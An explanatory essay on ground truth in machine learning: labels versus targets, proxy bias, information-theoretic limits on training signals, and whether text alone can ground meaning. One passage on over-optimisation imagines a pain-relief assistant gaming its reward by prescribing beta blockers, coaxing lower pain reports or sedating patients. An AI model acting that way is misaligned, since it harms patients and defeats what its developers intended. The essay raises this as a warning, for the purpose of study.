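# Ground truth for training AI: what text, sensors, checkable outcomes and people can and cannot supply

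## What ground truth means in machine learning

In machine learning, ground truth is the set of reference values that developers treat as correct when they train or test a model. For a program that sorts photographs of skin lesions, it might be a file that pairs each photograph with a pathologist's verdict, cancerous or benign. Training adjusts the program to match the verdicts, and its accuracy is the share of matches on photographs that the developers held back from training. Neither step checks the verdicts against the patients' actual condition, so if the pathologists make a consistent error, the program learns it, and repeating it raises the measured accuracy.

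Every AI system that learns depends on signals, which may come from text, sensors, answers that a program can check or people's judgements. Each signal should track something true. If it does so only loosely, or stops doing so in some cases, that limits what the system can learn and what its makers can know about it.

### From the field to the dataset

The Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of "ground truth" comes from a poem of 1833, where it means a fundamental truth, as Woodhouse reports in *On ‘ground’ truth and why we should abandon the term* (2021). The technical sense seems to come from aerial reconnaissance. Woodhouse found three documents from January and February 1964 in the CIA's online archive that use the term for conditions beneath the aircraft. One of them counts hourly weather reports, airport logs and flash photographs of the target as part of the ground truth.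 Civilian researchers in remote sensing, the measurement of the Earth's surface from aircraft and satellites, were using the term in print by 1965.

NASA's *Earth Resources Program Ground Truth Session* (1967), the record of a meeting in Houston, describes how researchers used ground measurements to calibrate an aircraft's heat scanner at a test site in Texas. The scanner had no internal reference signal, so its film showed lighter and darker patches but not their temperatures. Ground parties with radios measured crops and soil while the aircraft flew over. Just before, during and just after the flight, they also took the temperature of a highway, a reservoir, bare soil and painted plywood panels. Researchers plotted the film's density at those spots against the temperatures and used the resulting curve to read temperatures off the rest of the film.

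Even this ground truth relied on assumptions. The parties normally reported the temperature a surface would have had if it radiated heat perfectly, because correcting for reflected heat took further measurements. They chose large, uniform surfaces because an instrument on the ground could not average over plants and bare furrows as the airborne scanner did.

Scientists in the field objected to the term early on. In *Thermography*, Williams (1972) called it "simplistic, meaningless, and misleading" because it implied that looking at a thing on the ground was enough to learn the truth about it. He preferred "field observation". Woodhouse argues similarly from measurement theory that what people call ground truth is an accepted reference value, usually one from a method with less uncertainty than the method under test. The term also makes it hard to see that the measurement from above sometimes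 matters more than the one on the ground.

The term spread anyway. Woodhouse found it in some 27,000 articles outside remote sensing, more than 22,000 of them in computer science and engineering, where it lost its connection to fieldwork. The international standard *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines ground truth as the value of the target variable for one item of labelled data, and notes that this value need not match the real world. *Ground Truth Tracings (GTT)* (Kang, 2023) defines it more bluntly as what the system assumes to be true. A field party in Texas could be wrong about the soil but had at least been to the field, whereas a developer who downloads a labelled dataset has usually had no direct contact with what the labels describe.

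### Target, proxy and label

The term covers several things that need separate names. The *target* is the fact or quality that the model is meant to learn. A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for the target. A *label* is the value that a person or device recorded for a particular case. Google's *Datasets*, a page from a course for developers, gives the example of a company that wants to post helmet coupons to people who own bicycles, but whose data records only recent bicycle purchases. Ownership is the target, purchase is the proxy, and the "yes" in one customer's row is the label. If that customer bought the bicycle as a present for her nephew, the label is correct even though she may not own a bicycle.

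Engineers often call the recorded column the "target variable", which hides the difference between that column and what it stands in for. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses *Y\** for the unobserved thing that decision makers care about and *Y* for the observed stand-in. For example, *Y\** might be a patient's medical need and *Y* the cost of her care. A model's reported accuracy comes from comparing its prediction, *Ŷ*, with *Y*. People want to compare *Ŷ* with *Y\**, but the dataset does not contain *Y\**.

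The differences between *Y* and *Y\** often follow a pattern, which matters more than random error because random errors tend to cancel out over many cases. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) discusses courts that want to predict reoffending but have records of rearrest. Suppose 30 in every 100 people released from prison reoffend in each of two districts, and the police catch two thirds of reoffenders in the first district and one third in the second. The rearrest rates are then 20 and 10 in 100. A model that predicts these rates perfectly will rate people from the first district as twice as risky, and testing it against the arrest records will not reveal this error.

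Labels can also be entirely correct and still record something other than what users need to predict. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) discusses a 1995 project meant to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The labels were records of deaths. A neural network predicted them well, ranking a patient who died as higher risk than one who survived about 86 times in 100. But a second program, working from the same records, learned that asthma *lowers* a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because doctors had often sent them straight to intensive care, which saved many of them.

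The doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care, but hospitals record only which patients died under the care they got. The deaths were counted correctly, so cleaner labels would not have helped, which is Tal's main point. He calls the mismatch target specification bias, and it puts a model's accuracy in doubt even when every record is correct.

### Three kinds of training signal

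A column of labels is the simplest case, but a modern assistant learns from much more. For example, an assistant designed to relieve patients' pain receives information about a patient and recommends an action, such as a drug, a dose, a change of position or a call to the doctor. The target is whether the patient's pain eases. The assistant's developers can give it a training signal in three ways.

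They can have it *predict data*. The model receives the beginning of a medical note and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. Training then raises the probability of the word that did come next. The usual penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a model that gave the actual word a probability of 0.5 gets a penalty of about 0.7, and one that gave it 0.01 gets about 4.6. Developers can train on enormous amounts of text this way because the correct next word is already in the text and nobody has to label it. But the penalty only measures how well the model predicts the note, even when the note is wrong. If a nurse wrote "resting comfortably" about a patient in agony, training still rewards the model for predicting "comfortably".

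Developers can have a model *copy examples*. Somebody supplies a case and a response worth imitating, such as what an experienced pain specialist recommended. The arithmetic can stay the same, but a person has picked the responses, so the signal reflects that person's opinion of what a good response is. The model learns to do what the specialist does, including the specialist's habits. It gets no information about which recommendations worked unless somebody used the results to choose the examples.

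They can also *reward* it. The model produces its own recommendation and receives a numerical score from a rule, a sensor, a clinician or a patient. Training then makes high-scoring recommendations more likely. Of the three methods, only this one lets the model try something that no person ever wrote down and learn that it scores well. That makes the method attractive but also dangerous, since a recommendation can score well for reasons nobody intended.

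Developers commonly combine all three, starting with prediction. The next word in the note serves as ground truth first, then the specialist's answer, then the score.

### Does construction make every label equal?

In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue that people construct every ground truth by deciding which sources count, how to interpret observations, what values to record and who may assign them. Different decisions would have produced a different ground truth for the same task. They describe four "construction sites" where people make these decisions.

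Even direct measurement depends on someone's choice of instrument, its resolution, its position and how often it records. These choices can have lasting effects. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits used to train thousands of classifiers, contains images of 28 by 28 pixels because the computers of the 1990s could not comfortably handle the original 128 by 128. Anyone using those classifiers still has to shrink new scans to that size.

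When labeling requires specialist training, the labels come from expert interpretation. A well-known mushroom dataset, for example, takes its labels from an Audubon Society field guide. It classes mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous and doesn't record which ones they were.

Ground truth can also come from agreement among many people. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, includes only pictures that enough workers agreed showed a given thing. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries did the checking. The last source is synthetic data. For example, researchers have inserted artificial cancer nodules into real lung scans. They know exactly where those nodules are, but it is uncertain how closely the nodules resemble real ones.

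It is hard to dispute that choices of this kind change results. Högberg and colleagues cite Recht and colleagues, who found in 2019 that sampling images for ImageNet differently could shift the measured accuracy of classifiers by a large amount, with everything else held fixed. Florian Jaton, who spent 30 months embedded with AI teams, goes further in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, where he calls ground-truth datasets "limited and arbitrary". They are certainly limited, but "arbitrary" is a much stronger claim, and the fact that people could have chosen differently does not support it.

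For *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2023) spent 11 months watching managers at a health care organisation evaluate five AI tools. One tool classed mammograms as likely cancer or likely benign, and had made headlines by outperforming every expert in its test. When the managers looked into the labels behind that result, they found that the developers had asked a panel of radiologists to judge each case from a single mammogram, the same image the model received. The accepted standard is a biopsy result together with the patient's health over the following years.

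People construct both kinds of label. Even with a biopsy, someone decides who gets one and a pathologist interprets the slide. But the biopsy result also depends on the tissue, and the patient's later health depends on the disease, while a tumour that does not show on the image cannot affect the panel's label. If the target is whether the patient has cancer, biopsy with follow-up is therefore the better label. However, most patients never have a biopsy, so a dataset built only on biopsies would cover an unusual group of people.

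Högberg and colleagues also point out that radiologists disagree with each other, and with themselves when they see the same scan twice. This refutes the idea that experts are always right, but it fits poorly with the idea that there is no truth for them to get wrong. If a radiologist reads the same scan as showing a malignant tumour on Monday and a benign one on Thursday, at least one of the readings must be wrong about the tumour.

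The position paper recommends, among other things, building several ground truths for one problem and comparing the results, partly because the alternatives are "possibly better". That reason assumes some labels are better than others, and the paper never says that all labels are equal. Which labels are better depends on their purpose. Counting unknown mushrooms as poisonous is the right way to err for someone picking them to eat, but it spoils the data for a toxicologist.

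The constructed view is stronger where there may be no single fact to get right. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) contrasts recognising digits, where one shared truth is a reasonable assumption, with judging whether a comment is toxic, where annotators who disagree may each have a coherent reading. Whether a dataset has one shared truth has to be investigated task by task. Kang examined a product said to predict from a candidate's voice whether they will fit in with a team, and it is not at all obvious what fact about the voice a label could record. Labels for such tasks can still be more or less careful records of what a certain group of people thinks.

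Labelling pain seems more like labelling the tumour than labelling the toxic comment. When two nurses disagree about how much a patient hurts, they disagree about a fact, and the patient can correct them.

### Three questions for any source

The pain-relief assistant could learn from medical notes, a heart-rate monitor, clinicians' ratings of each patient's pain, or the patients' own reports. The monitor's readings are direct measurements, and the clinicians' ratings are expert interpretation. A patient's own report does not clearly fit any of the four construction sites, because the patient is neither a crowd nor someone interpreting another person's case.

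A developer choosing among these sources should ask whether each one depends on the target. For pain, the test is whether the signal would have been different if the pain had been worse. Heart rate partly passes this test, since pain can raise it. A clinician's rating passes if the clinician examined the patient, but much less clearly if she only read the chart. A line copied from yesterday's note fails, even if it was accurate yesterday.

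The developer should also ask what the source leaves out. Pain, fever, fear or a walk back from the bathroom can all produce a pulse of 110, so the reading alone doesn't identify the cause. The notes omit whatever nobody asked about. A clinician's rating misses pain that a stoical patient hides. The patient's own report depends most directly on how much it hurts, but infants and unconscious patients cannot give one. A rating from 0 to 10 also captures little of what the pain is like or what it stops the patient from doing.

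The remaining question is whether the source stays accurate once a system is trained to score well on it. In ordinary hospital records, a falling heart rate may go along with easing pain. But an assistant rewarded for lower heart rates may come to recommend beta blockers, which slow the heart whether or not the pain eases. An assistant rewarded for low pain reports may learn to coax patients into giving lower numbers, or to sedate them until they give none. This is called over-optimisation, which means training against a proxy past the point where a higher score still means a better result. A source can do well on dependence and coverage and still fail this test. Old records will not reveal the problem, because the doctors in them were treating pain and had no reason to slow a pulse to improve a score.

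## What it means for a source to carry information a system lacks

A summary of a patient's medical notes can track the patient's pain closely and still be useless to an assistant that has already read the notes. A developer choosing a source therefore needs to know how much it adds to what the system already has. Information theory, the branch of mathematics Claude Shannon founded in 1948, offers a measure of this. But the measure ignores how much work it takes to get an answer out of the data, which matters a good deal for AI systems.

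### Measuring what a source adds

*Entropy* measures uncertainty. When an event with probability *p* happens, its surprise is log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is one bit when *p* is a half. Entropy is the average surprise over all possible outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.47 bits, since the result is usually the expected one, and a two-headed coin has none.

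*Mutual information* is the average amount by which learning the value of one variable reduces the entropy of another. It is zero when the two are independent.

A developer needs a version that starts from what the system already has. Call the target *Y*, the source *S*, and everything available to the system *M*, which includes both its training data and the input in front of it. The *conditional mutual information* is then

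I(Y; S | M) = H(Y | M) − H(Y | M, S)

where H(Y | M) is the uncertainty about the target that remains given *M*, and H(Y | M, S) is the uncertainty that remains given *M* and the source together.

Suppose the target is whether a patient is in pain right now, and the notes leave it at even odds. The remaining uncertainty is 1 bit, and a new summary of the notes would not reduce it. The assistant asks the patient, whose answer is right 90% of the time whether or not there is pain. The odds are now nine to one, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the answer added about 0.53 bits. A heart monitor that gets the same question right 60% of the time would, alone, leave 0.97 bits and add about 0.03. The monitor is right two thirds as often as the patient but supplies about one eighteenth of the information.

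These figures depend on both the source and the information the system already has. If the notes had already made pain 95% likely, the same patient's answer would add only about 0.12 bits. Prior information can also make a source more informative. Suppose a ward uses two forms equally often, one on which a tick means the patient is in pain and one on which it means the patient is comfortable. A tick alone gives no information about the patient's pain, but if the notes record which form the nurse used, the tick shows whether the patient is in pain.

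Answers can also carry information in this sense when most of them are false. A patient who gave the wrong answer 90% of the time would supply the same 0.53 bits, because anyone who knew of the habit could reverse the answers. But to discover the habit, someone needs cases where they know by other means whether the patient was in pain.

### The data processing inequality

The summary adds no information because of a theorem called the *data processing inequality*. If *Z* is computed from *X* with no other input connected with *Y*, then I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X). Processing can keep or lose information about the target, but cannot add any. This holds even if the computation makes random choices, because those choices do not depend on the patient. So I(Y; S | M) = 0 for any source *S* that a system computes from *M* alone.

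AI developers routinely have a model write text, solve problems or play games, and then train it, or another model, on the result. Everything in that data comes from the model, its prompts and some random numbers, which computers usually also produce with a deterministic program. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the inequality then seems to make the data worthless, although several groups have found that such data improves models.

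One test case is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. It started from the rules and a learning procedure, both simple to describe, and saw no human games. It reached a superhuman level, with megabytes of information stored in its network. By Shannon's measure, it learned next to nothing. Another standard measure, the length of the shortest program that outputs a thing, gives the same result, since a short program can produce the trained network if it runs long enough.

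The theorem holds even here. The rules of chess determine the best moves in every position, so a player with unlimited computing power could find them by searching every continuation. If *M* is the rules and *Y* is the best move, H(Y | M) is already zero, and self-play cannot reduce it. No real player can finish that search, but Shannon's measure of uncertainty is zero whenever the data determine the answer, even if working it out would take longer than the age of the universe.

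Pain is different because the notes do not determine it. Even with unlimited computing power, the assistant would have only a 50% chance of guessing correctly whether this patient is in pain. It could write a million imaginary conversations with her and train on all of them without improving that chance.

### Information that a limited system can use

If computation separates the two cases, a useful measure of information should account for it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, since unlimited computation would decrypt them, but an analyst who cannot break the code learns nothing from them.

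Their remedy is to fix a family *V* of predictors that the analyst can actually run, such as linear formulas or neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor *f* takes an input *x* and gives a probability, written f[x](y), to the answer *y*. The uncertainty that remains is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in the family can achieve:

H_V(Y | X) = the minimum, over f in V, of the average of −log f[x](y)

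The *usable information* that *X* carries about *Y* is the improvement over having no input at all, which the symbol ∅ stands for:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

If *V* contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a narrower family, the data processing inequality can fail, so processing data can increase its usable information. Encrypted messages have almost no usable information for an analyst who can read plain text but cannot break codes, and decrypting them makes more information usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a neural network's internal representation may encode a fact in such a tangled form that its total information about the fact is high but its usable information is low.

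Xu and colleagues also prove that if *X* and *Y* are independent, usable information is zero for every family *V*. Decryption works because the scrambled text depends on the plans. Computation can make information usable only where some dependence exists, so it helps with chess but cannot help with a patient whose notes contain nothing related to what we want to know.

I(Y; S | M) also has a usable counterpart. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one predictor on a baseline alone, with zeros in place of the new source, and another on the baseline and the source together. The difference in their performance estimates what the source adds for predictors of that kind. Subtracting the baseline's score from that of a predictor given only the source would produce a different and sometimes misleading figure. If the notes and the monitor were equally accurate overall but right about different patients,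 that subtraction would give zero, even though using both would give better predictions than using either alone.

Finzi and colleagues object that the definition of usable information limits the computation needed to run a predictor but ignores the computation needed to find it. For example, if *V* is the set of all networks of AlphaZero's size, it includes the trained network even before training begins. By this measure, a chess position therefore has as much usable information about the best move before self-play as it does after thousands of hours of computing.

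Their own measure, *epiplexity*, puts one limit on the whole process. Imagine compressing a dataset *X* into two parts: a program that captures its patterns, and a code for whatever the program fails to predict. Let *P\** be the program that makes the total shortest, among all programs that run within a time limit *T*:

P\* minimises |P| + average of log(1/P(X))

The length of *P\** in bits is the epiplexity of the data, and the second term, the leftover surprise, is its *time-bounded entropy*. A file of random passwords has plenty of leftover surprise and almost no epiplexity, while a file that only repeats 01 has little of either. Finzi and colleagues estimated both quantities for a large collection of small images and found that over 99% of the information was random, mostly the exact values of pixels.

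They used cellular automata to test whether computation can create such structure. These are rows of cells, each on or off, that change step by step, with each cell's next state determined by its own state and its two neighbours'. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 steps. Under rule 15, the models soon learned everything there was to learn. Under rule 30, they made no progress and could not distinguish the output from random. Under rule 54, they kept improving with more computing power, and the estimated epiplexity was high. The three programs are almost equally short and used the same amount of computation, so running a computation does not by itself yield anything worth learning.

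This gives a better account of self-play. AlphaZero's trained network contains structure that an observer with limited time could not get from a description of the algorithm alone. I am wary of calling this structure new information about chess, because it follows from the rules, but the distinction makes no practical difference to a player who could not work it out from the rules in a lifetime.

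Epiplexity has two weaknesses as a guide to data. Researchers have to estimate it, and the simplest method, taking the area between a model's learning curve and its final loss, is admittedly crude. It also counts structure of every kind, relevant or not. In one of the paper's experiments, models trained on chess games with the final board placed before the moves learned more structure than models trained on the usual order. They were better at judging which side was ahead but no better at chess puzzles. *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses the measure to choose and generate training data, and reports gains over earlier methods. But high epiplexity doesn't show that data covers a given subject, since a model could learn all the patterns in an automaton rich in epiplexity without learning anything about patients' pain.

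### Absent, unextracted and unelicited information

When an assistant gets something wrong, it may lack the information in any of three senses. The three look alike from outside, and telling them apart takes experiments.

Information is *absent* when the system couldn't answer the question from what it has, even with unlimited computation. In the terms above, H(Y | M) is greater than zero. The essay *bits per sample* gives the example of a text that begins "Bob's favorite color is". The ending depends on Bob, so a more capable model without information about him will predict it no better. Similarly, if nobody has asked a patient about tonight's pain, last week's notes can't settle how bad it is, and only a new source can supply that information.

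Information is *unextracted* when the system's data contain it but the system has not computed it. An opponent's plans are unextracted if the system has encrypted messages describing them but has not decrypted them. Before AlphaZero began to play, it had the rules of chess but had not yet worked out from them how to play well. In a patient's notes, one page might record failing kidneys and another a steady dose of morphine. Together they imply that by-products of the drug may be building up in the patient's body, although no line of the notes states it. A system can get unextracted information through more computation or better training, or from a source that gives it the answer.

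Information is *unelicited* when the trained model holds it but does not use or express it in its answers. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They froze all of the more than seven billion adjustable numbers in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model, and added an adjustment governed by 13 new ones. They trained those 13 on school mathematics problems, rewarding each correct final answer. The model's score on a standard test rose from 76% to 91%.

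Thirteen numbers at two bytes each come to 26 bytes, or 208 bits, which is too little to contain a course in arithmetic. The ability must already have been in the frozen model, and the training found a setting that brought it out. The size of the effect is in some doubt, because a table in the same paper, with baselines from another group, lists the untrained model at 88% on that test. But the table also shows the model's average over six mathematics tests rising from 40% to 50% with 13 trained numbers, which is hard to explain unless the model already had some ability it wasn't using. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in their original training data, in which case the ability came from that text and the reward only made the model use it.

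There is no sharp line between unextracted and unelicited information. If a model answers correctly only after writing ten pages of reasoning, we could say that it already held the answer or that it worked the answer out, depending on how much computation we count as part of the model. Absent information is more clearly distinct in principle, because no amount of reasoning can supply it.

### How many bits one training signal can convey

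Sources also differ in how much information each training signal can carry. A *preference label* records which of two responses a person prefers. It has two possible values, so it can carry at most 1 bit, and it carries less if the model could already predict the choice. Labeling mistakes reduce the information further. If the two responses are equally likely to be better, and the person picks the better one three times in four, the label carries 0.19 bits about which is better.

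A *pass/fail reward* carries at most 1 bit per attempt, which it reaches when the model succeeds half the time. For a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts, the average falls to 0.08 bits, because failure is almost certain. A demonstration of the right answer would give that model 6.6 bits. The argument in *bits per sample* is that a model therefore learns very slowly from reward until it is fairly good, and that this helps explain why self-play works, because an opponent of equal strength keeps the success rate near half.

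The essay also mistakenly claims that a reward gives more information than a demonstration once the success rate passes 50%. The calculation compares the surprise of one particular answer with the average surprise over successes and failures. Anyone who learns the right answer can work out whether a given guess was right, so by the data processing inequality a demonstration is, on average, at least as informative as a reward.

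*LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines, derives the one-bit limit for the *policy gradient* method, the usual way of training language models by reward. The model produces an answer. The training program works out which change to the model would make that answer more likely, then multiplies the change by a single number that reflects how well the answer scored. Only that number depends on the scoring rule, so if it can take only two values, the update can reveal at most one bit about the rule. A model that never succeeds gets no information. The article adds that the limit may not apply to other methods, such as training a model to predict what it observes along the way as well as the final score.

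A page of text conveys far more information than a reward. A 500-word page is about 650 *tokens*, the words and pieces of words that language models process. Thinking Machines estimates that typical training text carries about 1 bit of surprise per token. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the AI governance research group Oxford AIGI, puts the figure at no more than 16 bits early in training and about 3 for most of it. A page therefore conveys between 650 and 2,000 bits once training is well under way, and about 10,000 at most. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) observes that a reward often comes at the end of an attempt that may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million rewarded attempts. Even if each reward conveyed a full bit, together they would convey only as much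 as 2,700 to 8,000 pages of text.

But these counts measure everything unpredictable in a signal, and most of it may have nothing to do with the target. The bits in a page of notes include dates, spellings and the choice between "comfortable" and "settled". There is at most 1 bit of uncertainty about whether the patient is in pain, so a thousand pages of notes could supply no more than 1 bit about it, and the patient's one-word answer supplied more than half of that.

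Morris and colleagues make a similar argument about learning a skill. When a model learns to copy a worked solution, nothing in the solution shows which features made it correct, so training pushes the model to reproduce the phrasing along with the arithmetic. When it learns from reward, it writes several solutions to the same problem. Features that lead to correct answers appear more often in the rewarded solutions, and irrelevant differences cancel out over many attempts.

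Morris and colleagues' results fit this. With 13 trained numbers, the model scored 83% when trained by copying and 91% when trained by reward. With 120, the scores were 84% and 95%, and copying needed adjustments 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reward. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the training method, because the copied solutions came from elsewhere while the rewarded ones were the model's own. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that copying might work differently if the model learned from its own solutions.

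A reward's relevance also depends on what it rewards. In the Thinking Machines derivation, the model receives bits about the scoring rule. For mathematics problems with known answers, that rule is close to what the developers want. The assistant rewarded for lower heart rates would receive bits about what slows the heart, which may not relieve the pain.

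## What can be learned from text alone

The pain-relief assistant would start out as a language model, and language models learn from text first. It would have processed millions of descriptions of pain without any contact with patients. Some philosophers and computer scientists argue that no amount of text can teach such a system what "pain" means. Others have tested text-trained models and found that they contain quite a lot of information about colours, sounds and bodies. Both could be right, since a system might contain a great deal of information about pain without understanding the word as a person does.

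### The dictionary and the octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up an unfamiliar character leads only to more characters, which lead to others. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, describe what is missing as a way to get from the symbols to the things they refer to. An adult who already speaks another language might eventually find one, as scholars have when deciphering dead languages, because she knows what people tend to write about. *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives Harnad's harder version, in which the learner has no first language and so has nothing to attach the characters to.

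Harnad called this the symbol grounding problem. *Grounding* is the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world it is about. Harnad built on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese uses a rule book to exchange Chinese characters with people outside. The people outside believe they are having a conversation. *An Essay concerning machine understanding* (2024) recounts that Harnad wanted to know how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own, instead of meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

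Harnad's argument requires only that *some* words must get their meaning from outside language. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from a definition. *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008), a paper from his group, treats a dictionary as a network of words that define other words and examines how many a reader must already understand to learn the rest. Once she knows enough of them, she can learn the others without looking up words endlessly.

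Harnad argued against the rule-based AI of his day. Bender and Koller (2020) made a similar argument against language models in *Climbing towards NLU*. Their paper followed a long dispute on Twitter in 2018, which *To Dissect an Octopus* recounts. Bender and Koller call the observable marks and sounds of language its *form*. They define meaning as the relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language.

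In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages along an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding patterns and learns to predict how one person will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and takes over one side of the conversation. It handles small talk well. But when the other person writes that a bear is chasing her and she has only some sticks, and asks what to do, the octopus cannot help because it does not know what bears or sticks are. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form has "a priori no way to learn meaning".

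The argument rests on three premises: that text contains only form, that a word's meaning is its link to something other than form, and that nobody can work out such links from form alone. The bear example supports the argument less than it seems to. The octopus has overheard only two people, who may never have discussed bears, so its data may not contain the advice it needs. Bender and Koller tried the question on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and got useless replies. Today's models have processed many guides to surviving bear attacks and answer it easily. That doesn't refute the argument, since a model could repeat good advice without understanding it, but it does mean that GPT-2's useless replies weren't good evidence for the argument.

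### Does meaning have to reach outside language?

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in a 2022 paper that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, as summarised by Xie and Alanwar (2026) in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* Philosophers call this view conceptual role semantics. Piantadosi and Hill rejected the premise that meaning is a link to something outside language. If they are right, a model that learns from text which words go together, which exclude each other and what follows from what has learned a good part of what those words mean.

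The view works well for a word like "contraindicated". Understanding it mostly means knowing what follows from it: the doctor should not give this patient this drug and should look for another. Medical text is full of such inferences. "Throbbing" is less straightforward, because a reader can learn that throbbing pain comes in pulses and often goes with migraines and abscesses, and still not know what it feels like. The inferences may be most of what the assistant needs to choose a treatment, but a patient means more than that by the word.

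Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that some of a system's internal states must connect to things in the world. They call this connection *referential grounding*, distinguish it from four other things that people call grounding, including connections to the senses and connections among words, and deny that it requires a body. On their account, an internal state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and has acquired the function of doing so through a history of selection or learning. The information can reach a model through people, as when someone looks at snow and writes that it is white, and the model is later trained on that sentence.

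The function is harder to get from prediction, which rewards a model for matching text whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can supply the function. Suppose clinicians mark down any recommendation that would be dangerous for a patient with failing kidneys. A state inside the assistant that tracks kidney health then persists through training because it tracks kidney health. They also accept that prediction alone may be enough in a few narrow domains, where researchers have found internal states that track the world.

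Xie and Alanwar attribute another reply to Anders Søgaard, that text probably contains enough information to recover what words refer to. Words occur together in patterns that are stable across languages and resemble patterns in other data, such as images. If so, a learner might match the network of words to the network of things by their overall shapes, without being shown which word goes with which thing. Harnad's dictionary reader could then also learn what the words mean, provided she had some experience of things to match the network to.

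### What assertions can and cannot reveal

Whether anyone can work out meaning from form is partly a mathematical question. In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) studied a learner that sees *assertions*, stretches of text that give indirect clues to what expressions stand for. Examples include a line of code that requires two expressions to be equal and a sentence in a pharmacy leaflet explaining that acetaminophen is the American name for paracetamol.

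The learner has to *emulate* meaning by giving each expression a representation that preserves relations such as equivalence, so that a program can tell from the representations whether two expressions have the same value. This is possible in a *strongly transparent* language, where each expression has the same value wherever it occurs, if the learner can find out whether any two expressions are equal. It could list every possible expression in a fixed order and represent each one by the earliest expression in the list that is equal to it. The search always ends, because every expression is equal to itself. "Acetaminophen" and "paracetamol" then get the same representation, and "ibuprofen" gets a different one.

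This can fail when the value of an expression depends on context. In a program, *x* may be 2 on one line and 7 on another. To establish that two expressions always agree, the learner would have to compare them in every context, and there may be infinitely many. Merrill and colleagues show that assertions are not enough for some classes of languages with this feature, and that emulating these languages can be uncomputable, meaning that no program could do it. Natural language also has this feature. The value of "it hurts here" depends on who is speaking, when, and where she is pointing.

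*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tested this by training small language models only on formulas from an artificial logical language. The models learned to evaluate the formulas and compare their values when the language was strongly transparent, but performed substantially worse when it was not. The paper reports a similar difficulty in English with sentences like "Lois Lane believes that Superman can fly", which may become false if "Superman" is replaced with "Clark Kent", although both names refer to the same man.

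These results weaken the claim that nothing about meaning can be learned from form, because in the transparent case a learner can work out from form exactly which expressions mean the same thing. But emulation falls short of grounding, since a learner could discover that acetaminophen and paracetamol are the same thing without knowing it is a drug. The negative result also concerns a learner that has to be right about every pair of expressions in every context, and human readers don't meet that standard either.

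### Borrowed grounding

One reply grants the models' abilities but credits them to the people who wrote the text. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that language models "circumvent" the grounding problem rather than solve it. They diagram two routes from a question to a claim about the world. On the first, a person interprets texts and also draws on direct experience of the world. On the second, a trained network turns a prompt into a string of words, which a person then interprets. The model's route includes no experience. The model finds patterns in how people describe the world, and these mirror patterns in the world because those people had observed it.

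Floridi and colleagues use this to answer the earlier objections. They accept that human concepts have roles, but argue that those roles depend on bodies and on the practice of giving reasons and being held to account, so a model that copies them has only "shadows" of meaningful language. They also argue that any state inside a model that tracks something in the world does so only because the writers' words already tracked it.

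It is hard to deny that the grounding comes through people, but it is much less clear how much follows from that. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France learned it from someone else's words, and Floridi and colleagues count reading documents among the ways that people become connected to Paris. The difference they point to is in the reader, who has walked around cities and can be asked to defend what she says, but the document carries the same information about Paris whoever reads it.

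A model that learns about the world only through text can hold no more information about it than the text carries, by the data processing inequality. It may still work out consequences of that information that no writer noticed.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the limit comes from the data rather than the training method. The researchers trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes about the scene, such as that a child takes a book from her mother. They gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for the scene notes and one for speech. To the model, "book" in the notes and "book" in speech were at first as different as any two words, and it had to learn the connection itself.

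The test used 100 common nouns and the measure of surprise from information theory:

gain = surprise at the spoken word when the scene contains a different object − surprise when it contains the matching object

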